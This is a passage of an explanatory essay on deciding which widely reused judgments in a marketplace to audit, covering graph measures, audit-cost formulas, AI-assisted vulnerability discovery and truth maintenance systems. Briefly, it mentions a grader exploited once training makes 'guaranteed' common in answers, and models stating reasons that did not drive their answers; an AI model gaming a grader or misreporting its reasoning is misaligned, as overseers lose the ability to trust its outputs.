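where N is the number of points in the graph, k_u is the number of judgments that u uses, and α, usually 0.85, is the chance of following a link instead of jumping. PageRank can detect an obscure judgment that feeds an important one. But a decision that uses ten judgments passes only a tenth of its score to each, even if any one of them could reverse it.

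Betweenness measures how often a judgment lies on the shortest path between two others. For each pair of points s and t, it takes the share of shortest paths from s to t that pass through the judgment, and adds up these shares. This detects bridges such as the reliability tier, which connects the label to the advertising decisions. But a judgment with no recorded inputs has a betweenness of zero, no matter how many decisions use it, because paths can start there but not pass through it.

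A dominator of a decision is a point that every path from the original evidence to that decision passes through. If the 250 advertising decisions use only the tier, the tier dominates them all. Finding dominators shows where there is no alternative path, but it misses cases where two paths look separate and fail together.

*Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (Niu, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) uses reach and dominators to set upper and lower limits on the damage from a broken link. If every input is necessary, everything the link reaches fails. If one surviving input is always enough, the only outcomes that fail are those for which every path uses the link. The true loss lies between these two numbers. For judgments, only the upper limit is safe, because a decision may come out the same whatever the judgment is, even if it has no other input.

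None of these measures uses the content of the decisions. Reliability engineering, the study of how equipment fails, has one that does. A component's Birnbaum importance, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the change in the system's failure probability when that component fails:

P(system fails | component fails) − P(system fails | component works).

Suppose a payout goes to a fraudster only if the label and the bank-details check both miss the fraud. The label misses 10% of fraudsters and the bank check misses 2%, independently. The system fails 2% of the time when the label fails and never when the label works, so the label's importance is 0.02. The bank check's importance is 0.10, because the label misses 10% of the fraudsters that the bank check misses. The bank check therefore matters more, even though it is more reliable.

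For a judgment, the equivalent of Birnbaum importance is the probability that changing the judgment would change a particular decision. The sum of these probabilities over all decisions is the expected decisive count. The average probability per decision is 10/1,000, or 0.01, for the seller label and 120/200, or 0.6, for the payment-route finding. Allocating an audit budget also requires considering how likely each judgment is to be wrong, which Birnbaum importance leaves out.

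### Different measures pick different packages

Researchers have tried several of these measures on software registries. In *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025), Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman started from the 5,000 most-used Java libraries and built a graph of 1.4 million libraries and releases. The top ten by PageRank and the top ten by betweenness had no entries in common. The graph treats each release as a separate point, and all ten PageRank entries came from three libraries. Log4j-core, the component with the Log4Shell flaw, ranked ninth by betweenness. Both lists included testing tools, which developers usually leave out of the finished program.

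The best measure also depends on what someone plans to do with the ranking. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) asked which of 718,750 Python packages most deserved support. They scored each package's recent maintenance from 0 to 10, then multiplied its reach by how far the score could rise or fall. Suppose one package reaches 10,000 others and scores 10, while another reaches 4,000 and scores 2. If neglect reduced either score to 0, the loss would be 100,000 points for the first package and 8,000 for the second. Raising both scores to 10 would add 32,000 points, all from the second package.

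By this measure, 730 packages (0.1% of the total) accounted for 80% of the possible gain and 82% of the possible loss. The top 730 by PageRank, which included only 425 of the same packages, accounted for 70% of the possible gain and 85% of the possible loss. PageRank was therefore slightly better at finding packages whose neglect would do harm and worse at finding ones to improve. Existing support did not follow either ranking closely. The 20,433 packages whose owners had received donations through GitHub Sponsors accounted for 28% of the possible gain. These figures come from a model that counts every dependent package equally, and Tsakpinis and colleagues did not test whether any of those packages would fail.

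*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) used a simulation to look for the best places to stop a malicious update from spreading through npm. In it, the maintainers of a few chosen packages pinned their dependencies to exact versions and checked each update before accepting it. Without this defense, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages would affect 1.93% of npm downloads on average.

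The researchers compared five ways of choosing which packages to defend, such as by downloads or number of direct dependencies. Betweenness multiplied by downloads worked best. Defending 100 packages chosen this way cut the risk by 30%, or by 76% if packages could also pin their indirect dependencies for everyone downstream, which npm did not allow. The simulation assumed the maintainers caught every malicious update immediately and did not include private software.

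Betweenness probably did well because each defended package blocked bad updates from the packages it used. It may therefore be a good guide to where the marketplace should check incoming judgments, but finding the judgment that would do the most damage if wrong is a different problem.

Reach is a poor guide to damage when inputs have substitutes. Niu and colleagues simulated three kinds of network in which a point failed only after losing at least half its inputs. Typical losses were 6% to 9% of what they would have been if every input had been necessary. They also tested a map of the Rio Grande and its tributaries under a rule that a point needed only one surviving input. The links ranked highest by estimated reach caused 10% as much loss as the most damaging links, while those ranked highest by betweenness caused 74% as much. Reach is also a poor guide for the seller label, because most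 of the decisions that use it have other evidence to fall back on.

### Finding the steps that matter in AI reasoning

The rerun test also works within a single AI response. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step can build on earlier ones. Researchers can change or remove a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sentence in a model's response affected the final answer. It used 20 of one model's responses to hard math questions. The responses averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model continued the response 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, the paper used only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. The more the final answers differed between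 the two groups, the more the sentence mattered. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than calculations did.

When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still follow automatically from an earlier plan. In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first planned to count four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught this mistake, because the multiplication is correct and the error is in the plan.

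Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's response changed its chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. In a small model's responses to math problems, only about 2% of steps changed that chance by more than 10 percentage points. One response contained two steps about a possible error in the model's work. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

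By this measure, even a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would have written it anyway. A step can also seem unimportant because its content comes back after its removal. If the marketplace deletes an agent's note that four shops share an owner, the agent may read the login records and write the note again. The note would then seem not to matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling until the content no longer came back, and only then measuring the effect. They found that important planning statements were hard to eliminate but had large effects once they were gone.

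Redundancy can also hide a step's importance, as it does when two fraud checks would each stop the same payout. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed steps cumulatively to find a small core that was still enough for the right answer. The core averaged 18% to 31% of the steps the model needed to reach its answer, depending on the model and the set of problems.

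Asking another AI model to pick out the important steps has not worked well. When Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose which steps to remove, it left a larger core than removing steps in random order, for all five models on both sets of problems. A method that used signals from inside the reasoning model beat random order in nine of the ten cases. In the study by Du and colleagues, the best AI judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in their measurements. These results come mostly from small models and math problems, but they suggest that reading an agent's log is a poor substitute for rerunning the agent.

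The decisive input may also come before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral questions and found that 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered. When the prompt included a hint at the unpopular answer, only 15% did, because the hint had usually determined the answer already. Steps near the end can also have no effect. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the later steps don't change its probability. If an agent writes "let me double-check" after that point, the check may not affect its decision.

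The result of a rerun also depends on what replaces the original judgment. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) studied a system in which one model finds a suspicious line of code, another predicts the type of flaw, and a third explains the problem. In 50 cases, adding the predicted type did not improve the explanations on any of five measures. Supplying the correct line and type improved them on two of the measures, which suggests that the third model was using its inputs. The marketplace should therefore try both deleting a doubtful judgment and, where it knows the right one, substituting it.

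### Dependencies missing from the graph

The lineage graph will leave out systems that use a judgment without declaring it. The marketplace could require every system to identify itself before reading a judgment, so that the store of judgments keeps a list of users. It could also estimate how many uses are missing from the records. For example, if staff check a random sample of decisions by hand and find 20 that used the label, but the records list only 16 of them, then the records include about 80% of uses. A recorded fan-out of 1,000 would then suggest a true one of about 1,250. Neither method would find a spreadsheet that someone exported last year and still uses.

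Upstream judgments are much easier to find than to rank. Niu and colleagues traced dependencies backward from a sample of outcomes in 1,620 simulated networks. Finding 90% of the origins required tracing only 7.24% of the outcomes on average, but getting a stable ranking of the links required tracing 87.7%. Real networks may require more tracing to find the origins. In Bioconductor, a collection of software for biologists, tracing 20% of the outcomes found only 48 of the 91 origins.

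Components can also share a base model without anyone recording it. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages for working with language models and found that one library, transformers, affected more than 1,300 others. But the map covers declared software dependencies, so it could miss two fraud checks that use different packages but send their evidence to the same model.

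Comparing two judgments' mistakes may show whether they tend to fail together. Suppose the marketplace tests the label and the bank check on 2,000 known fraudsters. If the label misses 10% and the bank check misses 2%, both should miss the same four or so if their errors are independent. If both miss the same 30, the bank check fails for 30 of the 200 fraudsters that the label misses, and the label's Birnbaum importance is 0.15 instead of 0.02. The cause might be a shared model, shared data, or fraudsters who are unusually hard to catch. Whatever the cause, changing one judgment at a time would not reveal the risk of both failing, so the rerun test should change both together.

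### Judgments that matter only in rare conditions

Suppose the label changes 10 decisions in 1,000 when all the other checks are running, but 900 in 1,000 when the bank-details service is down, which happens 1% of the time. The average is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 900 = 18.9 decisions per 1,000.

Nearly half of the label's effect therefore comes from service outages, which take up 1% of the time. A random sample of 100 decisions has about a 37% chance of including none made during an outage. It would be better to rerun some decisions with the bank check switched off, then weight the results by how often outages happen.

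This works only for conditions someone has thought to simulate, and a trigger as unusual as Log4Shell's would be easy to miss. If a judgment could do serious harm, the marketplace would also need people to search for the inputs that make it decisive.

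## When does auditing a widely reused judgment repay its cost?

An audit checks an upstream judgment against better evidence than the system used to make it. Suppose the marketplace could pay an expert $500 to audit its finding that one payment route is reversible. The expert would read the bank's terms and try to reverse a few test payments.

Say that 2% of findings like this one are wrong, and the expert would spot 80% of the mistakes. The rerun test put the finding's decisive count at 120, so a mistake would cause 120 wrong payouts, at an average loss of $500 each. Staff would catch a fifth of them in time without any audit. On average, the audit therefore saves

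0.02 × 0.8 × 120 × $500 × (1 − 0.2) = $768,

which is more than it costs. In general, an audit pays when

p × d × M × L × (1 − c) > cost,

where p is the chance that the judgment is wrong, d is the chance that the audit finds the error, M is the decisive count, L is the loss per wrong decision, and c is the share of wrong decisions that someone would catch anyway.

The phone seller's fraud label changes only 10 decisions. With the other numbers the same, auditing it would save $64 on average, so the audit isn't worth $500, even though five times as many decisions use the label as use the finding. The label would have to change at least 79 decisions for the audit to break even.

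M should include only decisions that the audit can still affect. If half of the 120 payouts have already gone out and the marketplace can't recover the money, the audit is worth $384, which is less than it costs. The audit's value also depends heavily on p, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If 1% of such findings are wrong instead of 2%, the audit is also worth $384. The marketplace learns p mainly by auditing, so the first few audits of a new kind of judgment are worth more than the formula suggests, much as a court's early investigations help it with later cases.

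The price of an audit also matters. If someone could check the seller's label properly for $40, that check would save $1.60 per dollar spent, slightly more than the $1.54 from auditing the payment route. But even a cheap audit saves almost nothing if d is close to zero, as it is when the same classifier rescores the same data.

### False alarms, repairs and mounting losses

An audit can also reject a correct judgment. Suppose the expert wrongly rejects 1% of correct findings, and acting on a false alarm does as much damage as acting on a wrong finding. A wrong finding causes an expected loss of 120 × $500 × 0.8 = $48,000, so false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $48,000, or about $470 per audit. That leaves about $298 of the $768, which is less than the audit costs. The audit stops paying for itself once the false-alarm rate passes about 0.6%.

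This happens because most findings are right to begin with. With these numbers, 38% of the expert's alarms would be false. The remedy is to review each alarm before acting on it. Only 2.6% of audits raise an alarm, so even a $2,000 review adds about $52 to the average cost of an audit. If the review is always right, the audit is worth its cost again.

Repair costs money as well. If correcting a wrong finding costs R, the audit leads to an expected repair bill of p × d × R. A $10,000 repair takes $160 off the value of the audit, and above $16,750 the audit isn't worth doing. With false alarms at a rate f and V standing for the $48,000, the full condition is

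p × d × (V − R) − (1 − p) × f × (V + R) > cost.

So far each wrong decision has cost the same. If losses grow faster than the number of errors, as they do for a seller who can survive one missed payout but not fifty, an even larger share of the budget should go to auditing influential judgments. Suppose the total loss is $10 times the square of the number of uncaught wrong decisions. Auditing the payment-route finding would then save about $1,475, and auditing the seller's label about $10. This raises the value of auditing the finding from 12 times that of auditing the label to 144 times.

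### Checking a verdict and sampling a scorer

The payment-route finding is one judgment, and an audit can settle whether it is right. A shared scorer, such as the fraud classifier, makes new judgments every day, and auditors can check only a sample of them.

If a scorer errs at rate e, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is about 5%, so auditors who find none can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

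The limit assumes that the auditors recognize every error. If they recognize only 80%, they can conclude from 300 clean cases only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. With full recognition, if they find three errors in the 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%.

Knowing a classifier's error rate doesn't correct its errors. To repair it, auditors usually have to find a pattern in its mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of all sellers, and half of these mistakes happen because the seller's address belongs to a freight forwarder. The auditors would probably need to see at least two such mistakes to suspect the address. A sample of 300 sellers has a 44% chance of containing two or more, and a sample of 1,000 has a 96% chance. For a scorer, then, d depends on the sample size as well as the auditors' skill.

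Random samples often miss errors on rare inputs. If one seller in 1,000 has a forwarding address and the classifier misclassifies every such seller, a random sample of 300 will include none of these sellers 74% of the time. Auditors can sample 300 sellers with forwarding addresses instead, but only if they already suspect that those addresses cause errors.

The limit also applies only to the mix of cases that the auditors sampled. The grader that passes any answer containing "guaranteed" looks nearly faultless until training makes the word common in answers. Fraudsters can change the mix on purpose by finding one kind of account that the classifier always marks as legitimate and opening hundreds of them. If someone has a reason to look for a scorer's errors, auditors have to look for them too and measure how much effort it takes to find one.

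### Should the most-used judgments come first?

The formula and the npm simulation both seem to favor auditing the most widely used judgments first. In the simulation, vetting 300 packages halved the number of unvetted packages behind an average installation. But a heavily used judgment can have a low decisive count, as the seller's label shows, and there are reasons to doubt the policy even when the count is high.

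Auditing a widely reused judgment may save little because people may already have checked it thoroughly. If years of complaints and reviews had cut the chance of error in the payment-route finding from 2% to 0.2%, auditing it would save only $77. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks on cryptographic methods that fit this pattern. An AI model used about $100,000 worth of computing on each. It found a serious weakness in HAWK, which is fairly new. AES has protected data since 2001, and researchers have studied it more than almost any other cipher. There, the model only improved an impractical attack on a weakened version. Two cases can't establish a rule, but we would expect this result if earlier checking had already found the easy weaknesses.

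However, wide use does not ensure that anyone has checked for flaws. Log4j's flaw survived eight years in thousands of programs. wolfSSL, an encryption library with a reputation for security, runs on billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the same AI model found that an attacker could forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, and so run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. As with Log4j, ordinary use was unlikely to expose the flaw, because triggering it required a deliberately forged certificate.

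Attackers may also move to another target. Suppose an attack that exploits the payment-route finding would cost the marketplace $60,000, and the attackers' next-best option would cost it $45,000. An audit that blocks the first attack then saves only $15,000. The event-stream attack showed that attackers don't need the most popular package. This doesn't weaken the case for auditing against accidental errors, because preventing one doesn't cause another.

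Audits also go out of date. If the marketplace renews its payment-route finding every month and the 120 decisions are spread evenly over a year, each version determines only 10 of them. Auditing one version is then worth $64, the same as auditing the seller's label. Software can change even faster. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle for updates to its stable releases because AI is finding so many bugs. Auditors can save money by examining only what has changed, but a small change can invalidate an assumption made in an earlier audit.

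Finally, an auditor that everyone uses is itself a shared judgment. Attackers turned the Trivy scanner into a way of stealing passwords, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists high-severity vulnerabilities in other security tools, including ClamAV, which scans files for viruses, and Suricata, which watches networks for intruders. Even an auditor that nobody attacks will miss some flaws. If one AI model audits every package in a registry and can't recognize a certain kind of flaw, every package with that flaw will pass the audit.

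A second auditor helps if it has different blind spots. Microsoft (2026) takes this approach in MDASH, its AI system for finding software flaws. One model flags suspicious code, another tries to refute the finding, and a separate advanced model serves as an independent check. If the second model can't refute a finding, the system treats it as more credible.

### Auditing compared with other checks

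The marketplace could check the payouts instead of auditing the payment-route finding. Suppose each check costs $5 and the checks catch 80% of the wrong payouts that staff would otherwise miss. Checking all 200 payouts that rely on the finding would save as much as the audit, but would cost $1,000. For the seller's label, it would cost $5,000 to protect 10 decisions.

A third option is to make a second judgment in a different way, perhaps from records of past refunds, and call in the expert only when the two disagree. Suppose the second judgment costs $100 and is wrong 5% of the time. The options then compare as follows:

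| Option | Average cost | Average loss avoided | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit the finding | $500 | $768 | $268 |
| Check all 200 payouts | $1,000 | $768 | −$232 |
| Second judgment, independent errors | $134 | $730 | $596 |
| Second judgment, errors correlated at 0.3 | $125 | $378 | $253 |

The second judgment is the best option if its errors are independent of the first one's, because the marketplace pays for the expert in only 7% of cases. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second judgment repeats about half of the first one's mistakes, and a direct audit is slightly better.

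Checking individual decisions has advantages that the table leaves out. It can catch mistakes unrelated to the payment route, and cases where the finding is right in general but wrong for a particular payout. It can also cheaply reveal that the finding itself is wrong. If it is, 120 of the 200 payouts are wrong, so a $5 check of a random payout has a 48% chance of exposing a mistake, and five checks, for $25, have a 96% chance. The same five checks would expose a wrong seller label only about 4% of the time, because so few decisions depend on it. These checks work only if a mistake is visible in a single payout, and a wrong payout may look fine until the marketplace tries to get the money back.

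### A $100,000 audit of an encryption standard

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a browser confirm that a website is genuine. In 2022, the US standards agency NIST asked for new schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and HAWK was one of the candidates to reach the third round. If NIST had chosen it, many programs could have relied on a single judgment that HAWK was secure.

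The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model attacked it. The researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, and Mythos Preview found one that worked. In a small example of the value of a second opinion, one of the model's agents had rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and succeeded.

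The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The resulting attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but restoring their intended security would mean doubling the keys, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

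The audit came at an unusually good time. No program in use had to change, so repair cost almost nothing, and no decisions relied on HAWK yet. But nobody can say how much loss the audit avoided, because NIST might have rejected HAWK anyway, or another reviewer might have found the weakness first. Suppose there was a 1% chance that HAWK would have come into wide use with the flaw unnoticed. Spending $100,000 to find it was then worthwhile if the flaw would have cost more than $10 million once HAWK was widely used.

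That calculation uses hindsight. Someone deciding whether to pay for such a search has to account for searches that find nothing. If only one search in ten succeeded, the threshold would be $100 million. Anthropic tried several other ciphers and published the strongest attacks it had found, so the HAWK result doesn't show what a typical search would yield.

The $100,000 also excludes people's time. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to confirm, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is too slow to run. Mythos Preview developed it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. When an audit produces an argument instead of a demonstration, checking the argument can take longer than the audit itself.

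### Many flaws found, fewer repaired

Anthropic has also used its models to search widely used open-source software for security flaws. Its dashboard showed these totals on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
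| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total and prioritized serious flaws, so false alarms may be more common among the rest. The figure also counts duplicates and real flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because the faulty code rarely runs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings had turned out to be the same flaw. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's review.

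Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the reported flaws. This share should rise, because repairs take time and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic may also miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. But a repair in the original software protects only the people who install it.

The delay was already clear in May, when maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier questioned the figures. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and he criticized the company for withholding details. Anthropic releases the details later to avoid helping attackers before a flaw is repaired, so outsiders can't easily assess the results in the meantime.

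The audit formula assumes that discovered errors get corrected. If only 12% of them were, the payment-route audit would be worth $92 instead of $768, and the marketplace would do better to spend its next $500 on repairs than on another audit.

False alarms use up the same scarce time. A popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Some projects now get hundreds at once, often from people who used AI and can't answer questions about what it found. Filtering the reports first moves the work of checking them from the maintainers to the auditor. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot of MDASH in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

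None of these counts measures avoided losses. Repairing a flaw prevents no loss if nobody would have exploited it, and Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had used very few of the flaws found by AI. However, some of the others may have escaped attack only because someone found and repaired them in time. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare break-ins at similar projects with and without an audit. Anthropic has more findings than its reviewers can handle at once, so it could create such a comparison by reviewing some of the less serious findings in random order.

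Anthropic reports one avoided loss with a dollar figure, a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But this was a check on a single transaction, so it is weak evidence about the value of auditing shared code. It is also a success that Anthropic chose to publish, without reporting how many transactions the model examined or how many legitimate ones it delayed.

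### When the repair causes the damage

The programming language PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its developers announced two critical flaws that AI had helped find. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) carried a headline warning that the problem could take down 70% of the internet, a figure that describes how widely PHP is used rather than the harm that followed.

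PHP's external security audit raised one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The developers couldn't agree on a repair. Some options would have broken existing programs, and others would have required changes to many extensions written by other people. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and the few people who knew that part of PHP well were busy. Work stopped and restarted until AI companies reviewed the code in August 2026. The 2024 audit therefore prevented no losses for two years, partly because PHP's wide use made every possible repair more disruptive.

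The repair had to be quick after the announcement, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. On November 17, an internal network at the US National Security Agency failed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

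Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had serious outages that month, but the evidence that rushed patching caused them is weaker. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that banks and the NSA had privately told Congress otherwise, saying that organizations had installed more patches at once than their systems could handle.

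R should include the damage a repair might do, as even one confirmed case shows. For example, a 5% chance of causing a $200,000 outage adds $10,000 to a repair's expected cost. The repair work itself is also expensive. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos, and that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025.

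Delaying repairs is risky once a finding is published, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can now turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time for repairs. An audit can therefore make people less safe for a while if it reveals more flaws than anyone can repair. This risk arises mainly when attackers could exploit the findings. If the marketplace finds 50 wrong seller labels and can correct only 10 this week, the other 40 do no more harm than before.

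### Directing judges' attention

Courts have had to ration their checking for decades. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) reports that the caseload of the US federal courts of appeals grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010. Panels of three judges decide most appeals, and a larger group of the court's judges can review a panel's decision. These larger groups now review only 0.19% of decisions, down from 1.5% in 1964. The paper also cites research in which two of these courts reversed fewer civil judgments as their immigration workload grew, which suggests that busy judges let more errors through.

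Copus proposes that a court use its own record to decide which rulings its judges should check. A model trained on past appeals would estimate how often the court had reversed similar cases, using details such as the subject, the lower-court judge and the text of the briefs. If a panel upheld a judgment that the model gave a 90% chance of reversal, the court would flag the decision and send it to judges outside the panel, who could comment or call for a review. Unpublished flagged decisions would also go on a public list of high-risk cases.

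A model prediction near 0% or 100% would also mark an easy case, which judges can probably decide correctly without much time. A prediction near 50% would suggest that the law is unsettled, so a carefully reasoned precedent would be especially useful.

In the audit formula, flagging raises p for the decisions that judges review. The marketplace could also benefit from flagging labels that differ from the ones it gave to similar sellers. If 20% of flagged labels were wrong, compared with 2% of all labels, the break-even decisive count would fall from 79 to 8. Auditing the phone seller's label would then be worth $640 if the system had flagged it.

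Copus illustrates the proposal with a model of one court, the Ninth Circuit. But an unusual decision can be correct. When a whole court has been making the same mistake, as many did when they repeated the claim about sex offenders, the mistaken decisions look normal and the first judge to correct them looks like the outlier. Copus discusses this bias toward the status quo and the danger that lawyers would learn to write briefs that steer the prediction.

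The flagging model would also be a shared scorer, and judges who reviewed only flagged decisions would never learn how many errors it had missed. To estimate that number, they would have to spend some of their time on decisions picked at random, most of which would be fine.

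## How are decisions corrected once the upstream judgment proves wrong?

If the marketplace learns that the phone seller is honest, it must stop new decisions from using the fraud label, find the decisions that have already used it, and decide which of those to reverse.

The first step is to stop using the suspect judgment in new decisions, because wrong decisions accumulate until then. This doesn't require proof that the judgment is wrong. If the label affects four decisions a day, leaving it active during a 30-day investigation exposes another 120 decisions to a possible error. Meta took that risk when it left the police cartoon in its bank for a month after an alert. The marketplace must also suspend anything it calculated from the label, such as the reliability tier, or the advertising decisions will keep using the old result.

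The marketplace can find all 1,250 past decisions by following the lineage forward from the label. Without lineage, it could pull every decision about the seller since the date of the label. That list would be too long, but it would probably include most of the affected decisions. Searching by seller would fail for an agent's conclusion, which may have affected sellers it doesn't mention.

The third task takes the most thought because the right correction varies by decision. Before the marketplace added its extra checks, the label determined 700 of the 1,250 decisions. Rerunning all the decisions without the label would identify those 700. The marketplace can still release the payouts it withheld. It can't go back and show a listing last March, so it can only compensate the seller for lost sales. If it refunded buyers too readily, it should repay the seller itself, because taking the money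 back would hurt buyers who did nothing wrong.

Hopkins and colleagues use the term recourse for stopping a harm, repair for correcting it, reparation for compensating for it, and prevention for keeping it from happening. Here, withdrawing the label is recourse, releasing the payouts is repair, and paying for the lost sales is reparation. Retraining the classifier so that it no longer flags freight forwarders as suspicious would be prevention.

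Sometimes it is cheaper to correct everything than to work out what needs correcting. Suppose each of the 250 decisions based on the tier was worth $3 to the seller, and reviewing one costs $5. Reviewing them all and paying for the 130 that the label changed would cost $1,640. Paying for all 250 without review would cost $750.

### Keeping the reasons for each belief

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) addresses a version of this problem. It describes a program that stores the reasons for each belief so that it can withdraw the belief if the reasons fail. A reason can require some beliefs to be present and others to be absent. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons is valid and "out" if none is, which doesn't mean the belief is false.

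Take the agent that linked the four shops. The marketplace now discovers that the computer they all used is in a public library:

| Belief | Recorded reasons | After the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The four shops have one owner | They used the same computer, and nothing indicates that it is public | Out |
| The shops' reviews are fake | The four shops have one owner | Out |
| The third shop should stay frozen | Either the four shops have one owner, or the third shop used a stolen identity document | In |

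The program withdraws the conclusion about the reviews because its only reason is gone, but keeps the freeze on the third shop because it has a second reason. It does this by following the links from the discovery, without rechecking anything unrelated.

Circular reasons can keep a belief in place after its original evidence is withdrawn. Suppose an agent had also recorded the fake reviews as evidence that the shops have one owner. Each belief would then support the other, and a program that only checked whether every belief still had a reason would keep both. Doyle's program avoids this by requiring each belief to have a chain of support that doesn't loop back on itself.

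Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead describes a program that stores the smallest sets of assumptions that would support each belief. The freeze on the third shop would have two sets, one containing "the computer is private" and the other "the document is stolen". If an assumption fails, the program crosses out every set that contains it, and a belief survives if it has a set left. The marketplace could therefore see in advance which beliefs would lose all their support if a given assumption were wrong. However, the number of sets can grow very quickly, since 20 assumptions can combine in more than a million ways.

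Both programs treat support as all or nothing, but evidence usually comes in degrees. In the earlier example, the shared computer and a check of tax records together put the odds of a single owner at about 6.3 to 1. Without the computer, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 61%. The belief still has some support, so the marketplace has to decide whether that is enough for what it wants to do.

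A truth maintenance system also depends on the recorded reasons being the real ones. Rules in a 1970s program used exactly the reasons they listed, but a language model may write down a reason that had little effect on its answer. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose storing agents' beliefs and the evidence for them outside the model, and blocking changes with little evidence. This would make the stated reasons easier to inspect, but it would not guarantee that the model used them.

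### What deletion leaves behind

Withdrawing a belief doesn't undo what people or programs did because of it. When the agent's note about the owner is marked "out", the first of the frozen shops stays frozen until a person or program unfreezes it. If the marketplace's finding about the payment route is wrong, the money it released early may be in a fraudster's account abroad, and correcting the database won't recover it.

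Deleting a judgment can make correction harder if it also erases the history of which decisions used the label, because the marketplace can then no longer find them. It is safer to mark the label as withdrawn, block further use and keep the history, much as accountants cancel a wrong entry with a new one instead of erasing it.

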